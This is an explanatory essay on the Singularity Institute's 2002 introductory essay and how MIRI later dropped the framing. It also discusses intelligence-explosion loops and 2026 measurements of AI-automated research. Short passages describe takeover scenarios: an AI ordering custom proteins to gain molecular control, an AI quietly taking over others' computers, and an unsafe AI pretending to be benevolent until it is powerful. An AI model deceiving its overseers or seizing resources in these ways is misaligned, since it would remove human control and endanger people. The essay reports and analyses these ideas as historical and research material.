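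This second argument is better than the one from the fossil record, which covers only the range from apes to humans. Brains may also have improved faster because intelligence became more useful to our ancestors, not because it was easy to improve. But an AI could use its gains to improve its own thinking in ways that people can't. That is a reason to expect a higher *k* than the human economy has had, though it doesn't establish that *k* would be far above 1.

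### Software, chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divide Yudkowsky's loop into three. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chips. They expect AI to take over software first and chip production last. They estimate that the delays get longer in the same order, with about three months to train a new model, many months to put new chip technology into production, and years to build a new factory.

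Each loop could add to the ones before it. An explosion could need only software, software and better chip technology, or both of these and robot-built factories. If software research ran into diminishing returns, better chips could still let the loop take off later.

Davidson and colleagues say that progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to research more than doubles the output. For software, their best estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort. The same chips could then do 2.3 times as much AI work, including AI research, so the next doubling would come sooner. But the figure could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 3.6. At 0.4, doubling the effort would make the software only 1.3 times as efficient, and progress would slow. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 percent, rising to about 75 percent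 with chip technology included and 90 percent with all three loops. These figures leave out obstacles such as regulation and war, so the real chances are lower.

They also estimate how far away the physical limits are. Software alone might improve AI as much as a ten-trillion-fold increase in computing power would. If the recent relationship between computing power and ability held, that would equal about four jumps the size of the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, language models that OpenAI released in 2020 and 2023. That would leave a lot of room for progress before it reached Hawkins's limits, though the estimate assumes that past trends would continue far beyond what has been measured.

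### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI already does part of the work in the software loop, so researchers can look for signs of a speedup. *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google's safety report on one of its DeepMind models, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term usually means that a system repeatedly uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, but here it covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI wrote more than 75 percent of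 the laboratory's production code, yet about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. The two accounts are compatible if AI has become important to the work but hasn't yet made the whole process much faster. The pace may also have changed between October and late November, but the article doesn't include a new measurement of it.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies disclose how much of their AI research and development is done by AI. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work at the company. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the figure is for August and had been below 1 percent in February. Claude did none of the measured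 work entirely on its own.

To get these numbers, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. A grader other than Claude would have been better. The share of tasks is also a poor measure of speed. If all tasks took equally long, and Claude finished its 26 percent instantly while the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast.

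The same problem affects a more striking number that Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*: its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has examined how work other than coding limits the benefit. If that other work took half of an engineer's time and every piece of code required it, even instant coding could only double output. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work also got faster, or that engineers now do less of it for each line of code.

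To see whether the pace of progress had changed, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it.

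This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to work. But a single doubling of the pace is compatible with every row of the table, because a runaway needs each speedup to lead to another at least as large. The well-defined tasks also leave out much of the judgment that research requires. Chalmers anticipated this difficulty when he warned that AI might keep getting better at programming without improving as much at other things.

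METR also looked for bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration and found none, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the assessment most relevant to whether the gains will shrink.

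## How did the institute use the essay, and what became of the framing?

The Singularity Institute used *What is the Singularity?* to introduce newcomers to its work. A companion piece, "Why Work Toward the Singularity", went online with it. In November 2005 Wikipedia's article on the institute called them its "two main introductory pieces", and the April 2011 version used the same phrase.

The essay explains what the Singularity would be, and the companion explains why people should want it. *Singularity Summit 09* (2009), a post on a technology policy blog, reprinted a long passage from the companion. In it the institute argues that nobody can set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could achieve, since any limit might have a simple workaround that humans aren't clever enough to see. People can set lower limits, because if they can see how to solve a problem with more or faster human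 thinking, a smarter-than-human mind could probably solve it too, perhaps by another method. The institute also guesses that its supporters share a sense of "having the chance to win a victory for humanity".

The argument about lower limits covers what a smarter mind could do for people, but not whether it would want to. The institute addressed that question elsewhere. According to Yudkowsky's announcement, the October 2002 upgrade added 12 short introductory articles on subjects including Friendly AI. The later "Why We Need Friendly AI" was an edited transcript of a talk he gave in 2003 to supporters of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization.

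By 2004 the institute was describing itself in the essay's terms. A blogger, Nova, in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, copied the description on 26 April of that year. In it, the institute predicts that people will become capable of "technologically creating smarter-than-human intelligence" within years or decades, and calls itself a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". In its tax filings from the same period, the institute gave its purpose as creating a Friendly AI. The two statements are compatible if that AI was to be the Singularity, but the copied description doesn't specify what kind of mind the institute wanted. The full description may have, since Nova left out some text just before the description's last sentence.

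### How far the definition spread

A few other websites repeated the definition. The web directory Curlie's page on the Singularity, last updated in February 2021, opened with the essay's first sentence, word for word. Explaining the Future, a futurist's website, attributes the definition to the institute but prefers a broader one based on "exponential and disruptive technologies".

These copies don't show that the definition was widely accepted. Even the 2011 Wikipedia article on the institute equated the Singularity with Good's intelligence explosion, which was expected to follow the creation of advanced AI. LessWrong now gives the term several meanings, from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

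The institute helped blur the word's meaning. From 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. According to Wikipedia, 1,300 people attended the first, at Stanford University. The keynote speaker was Kurzweil, whose sense of the word Yudkowsky had dismissed four years earlier as a "mutant spinoff". Smart and Yudkowsky also spoke. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and later recalled that the interview went badly because Horgan had taken him for a disciple of Kurzweil. This recollection appears in the introduction to Horgan's second interview with him, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

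### An introduction without a warning

In the 2010 copy of *What is the Singularity?*, Yudkowsky never warns that a smarter-than-human mind could harm people, and he never mentions Friendly AI. He comes closest in his argument about how soon AI could become powerful, where he mentions the "less formal absorption" of computing power on the internet, which presumably means taking over other people's computers without asking.

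Yudkowsky had already thought about the danger of hostile AI. The institute's article *What is Friendly AI?* (May 2001) distinguished AI that benefits humanity on the whole from the "hostile" machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. A month later, Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length study of how to design a benevolent AI.

Before that he had cared mostly about speed. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an early forecast that is apparently his. The forecast gives humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival and predicts a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, five years ahead of the most realistic date for a self-improving AI. If war was likely to kill everyone and a superintelligence wasn't, hurrying was the safe choice, so the writer is not "picky about what kind of Singularity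 I'll accept".

Yudkowsky later gave up the second half of that reasoning. In a December 2004 mailing-list message, he wrote that he had been "mistaken" earlier in his life "about the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls that until 2000 he had looked for reasons not to spend his time on the morality of AI. According to Timelines, he realized between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily follow human morality.

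The essay therefore dates from the middle of this change or just after it. He may have left the danger out because the website covered Friendly AI on other pages. Still, a visitor who read only the essay would have learned why the Singularity mattered without learning that it might kill them.

### The 2007 introduction

Yudkowsky put the danger into his *5-Minute Singularity Intro*, a talk he wrote for a small conference in 2007. He kept the essay's feedback loop and its example of people with brain-computer interfaces designing better ones. He then described what an AI that thinks enormously faster than a human might do: work out how proteins fold, email a DNA sequence to a company that makes proteins to order, and have the proteins assemble into a machine that builds other machines. Within days, it might have full control over matter at the molecular scale.

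The AI could use this to feed the hungry, heal the sick or "instantly wipe out the human species". The outcome depends on how the AI is made, and so on "exactly what kind of minds go through the tipping point". All humans share the same basic brain design, so they fill one small dot in the space of possible minds, and "AI" covers everything outside it. Asking what "an AI" would do is therefore a mistake, because different AIs would do different things.

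The protein story is only an illustration, and each step could fail, but the point about different minds doesn't depend on it. That point corrects a weakness in the 2002 essay, where Yudkowsky treated the future after the Singularity as something nobody could foresee. In the talk, people can affect that future by choosing what to build. The talk also uses "intelligence explosion" where the essay has "Singularity", but that wording may not be original. The surviving text calls his nonprofit MIRI, so somebody edited it after the 2013 renaming.

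The first mind's goals would matter less if it grew kinder as it grew smarter. Yudkowsky explains on his personal website why he doesn't expect that. If you offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. A mind that can choose its own modifications should likewise tend to reject any that would change its goals. The argument assumes that the mind has settled goals and can foresee how each change will affect them. Yudkowsky calls it rough and says he is trying to work out a formal theory.

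### The website falls behind

By 2010 the institute was describing its work as preventing a disaster. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to make a catastrophic intelligence explosion less likely. In the web version they warn that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop, and that such an AI could cause human extinction.

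The 2010 paper also uses "the Singularity" differently, as a later name for the intelligence explosion rather than for the first smarter-than-human mind.

In *Singularity Summit* (2010), the charity evaluator GiveWell described the institute's mission as lowering the risks of AI. Its reviewer took those risks seriously but didn't consider the institute a strong choice for donors.

Parts of the institute's website still gave the opposite impression. In 2011 a LessWrong user who had committed to donate found a page where the institute said it existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity" and so bring its benefits sooner. When asked, the institute replied that the sentence was out of date. One defender said that "Singularity" there had meant a good Singularity, and that the institute had since made the bad kind so well known that its old pages looked reckless. But another reader pointed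 out that the institute had also promised on that page to save millions of lives by bringing the transition forward a few years.

The case for speed depends heavily on a good outcome. In the early 2000s, about 55 million people died each year, so if the Singularity ended death, reaching it three years sooner would save about 165 million lives. But about 6.3 billion people were alive then. If hurrying raised the chance of human extinction by more than about 2.6 percentage points, it would take more lives on average than it saved, even without counting future generations.

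The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), updated that August, gives the mission as "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society." The mission keeps the phrase from the essay's first sentence, but the institute now takes for granted that such intelligence will be created and works on the consequences. The plan also called for a new website and more introductory material like its "Singularity FAQ".

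MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* is probably a later version of that text. Unlike the essay, it includes a test of what counts as smarter than human: a machine must achieve goals more effectively than humans can, in a wider range of environments.

### Giving up the name

In December 2012 the institute handed the Singularity Summit to Singularity University. This Silicon Valley organization had opened in 2009 to prepare leaders for accelerating change, the meaning of "Singularity" that Yudkowsky's definition was supposed to replace. MIRI (2013) explained the following month that the institute had also agreed to change its own name so that people wouldn't confuse the two. Some accounts say that it also sold the name and its web domain. By August 2013 Singularity University was running singularity.org, according to Timelines.

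The institute put most of the money from the Summit into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). It had other reasons to want a new name. In its market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". When its new website opened in February 2013, MIRI said the design reflected a move from "movement-building" to technical research. The mission stayed the same. In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one user welcomed the change because "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

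Yudkowsky came to a similar view. On his personal website, he writes that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when the institute began, but has since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and he tells readers to "forget the word". He slightly overstates how narrow the meaning was in 2000, since he had already complained about looser uses of the word in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* four months before the institute's founding.

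He also calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes the essay. Yet right after telling readers to forget the word, he restates the essay's definition without using it, saying that technology will soon break the upper limit on intelligence that has held since modern humans appeared.

He changed more of the framing in the second interview with Horgan, where he called "Singularity" a "suitcase word" packed with incompatible meanings and said he had stopped using it. The only technological threshold he still cared about was AI software becoming capable of strong self-improvement. In 2002 he had ranked self-improvement below smarter-than-human intelligence.

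He also no longer expected the first superhuman minds to come from merging humans with machines. He compared such a merger to fitting a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, which engineers could hardly attempt until cars had existed for a hundred years. Even then, the horse would lose a race against a car.

### Is the Singularity a religious idea?

Horgan objected to the idea of the Singularity as well as the word. In a 2008 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he called it "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds" and argued that a longing for transcendence was distracting engineers from problems such as poverty and climate change. The institute's early writing lends some support to his view. It offered followers a victory for humanity and an escape from death, and the essay says of the Singularity that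 "there are no metaphors left".

When Horgan asked him why this was wrong, Yudkowsky answered, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." He argued that whether self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion or a fizzle depends on facts about algorithms. Some people will be escapist in either case, so their escapism is weak evidence. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in the closet, which you settle by looking rather than by observing that only foolish people believe in goblins.

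He also suggests ways to get some idea of what to expect. For example, if AI were going to stall around the human level, he would expect computer chess to have shown diminishing returns once programs passed the best humans, but it didn't.

Yudkowsky is right that a person's motives can't make a claim about AI false. But they can affect how far others should trust that person's judgment on a question nobody can yet check, and much of his case depends on judgment. Still, his record doesn't fit Horgan's picture well. In the interview he says that MIRI's work would prove unnecessary if, among other conditions, all sufficiently advanced AIs turned out to be nice. That is close to what he used to believe, and he gave up that comforting belief for a frightening one. A critic could reply that religions have apocalypses as well as paradises, but a likeness to religion doesn't show whether an AI's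 gains would grow or shrink.

### What MIRI kept

In 2023 MIRI turned toward policy and public communication. In January 2024 it called for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems much better. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, which argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would threaten human survival.

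MIRI still holds the essay's central belief that creating minds smarter than humans would be a turning point unlike any other. It has dropped the word "Singularity", most of the essay's routes to such minds, and the enthusiasm for creating them. In 2004 it described itself as devoted solely to creating a smarter-than-human mind, and it now wants governments to stop anyone from building one.
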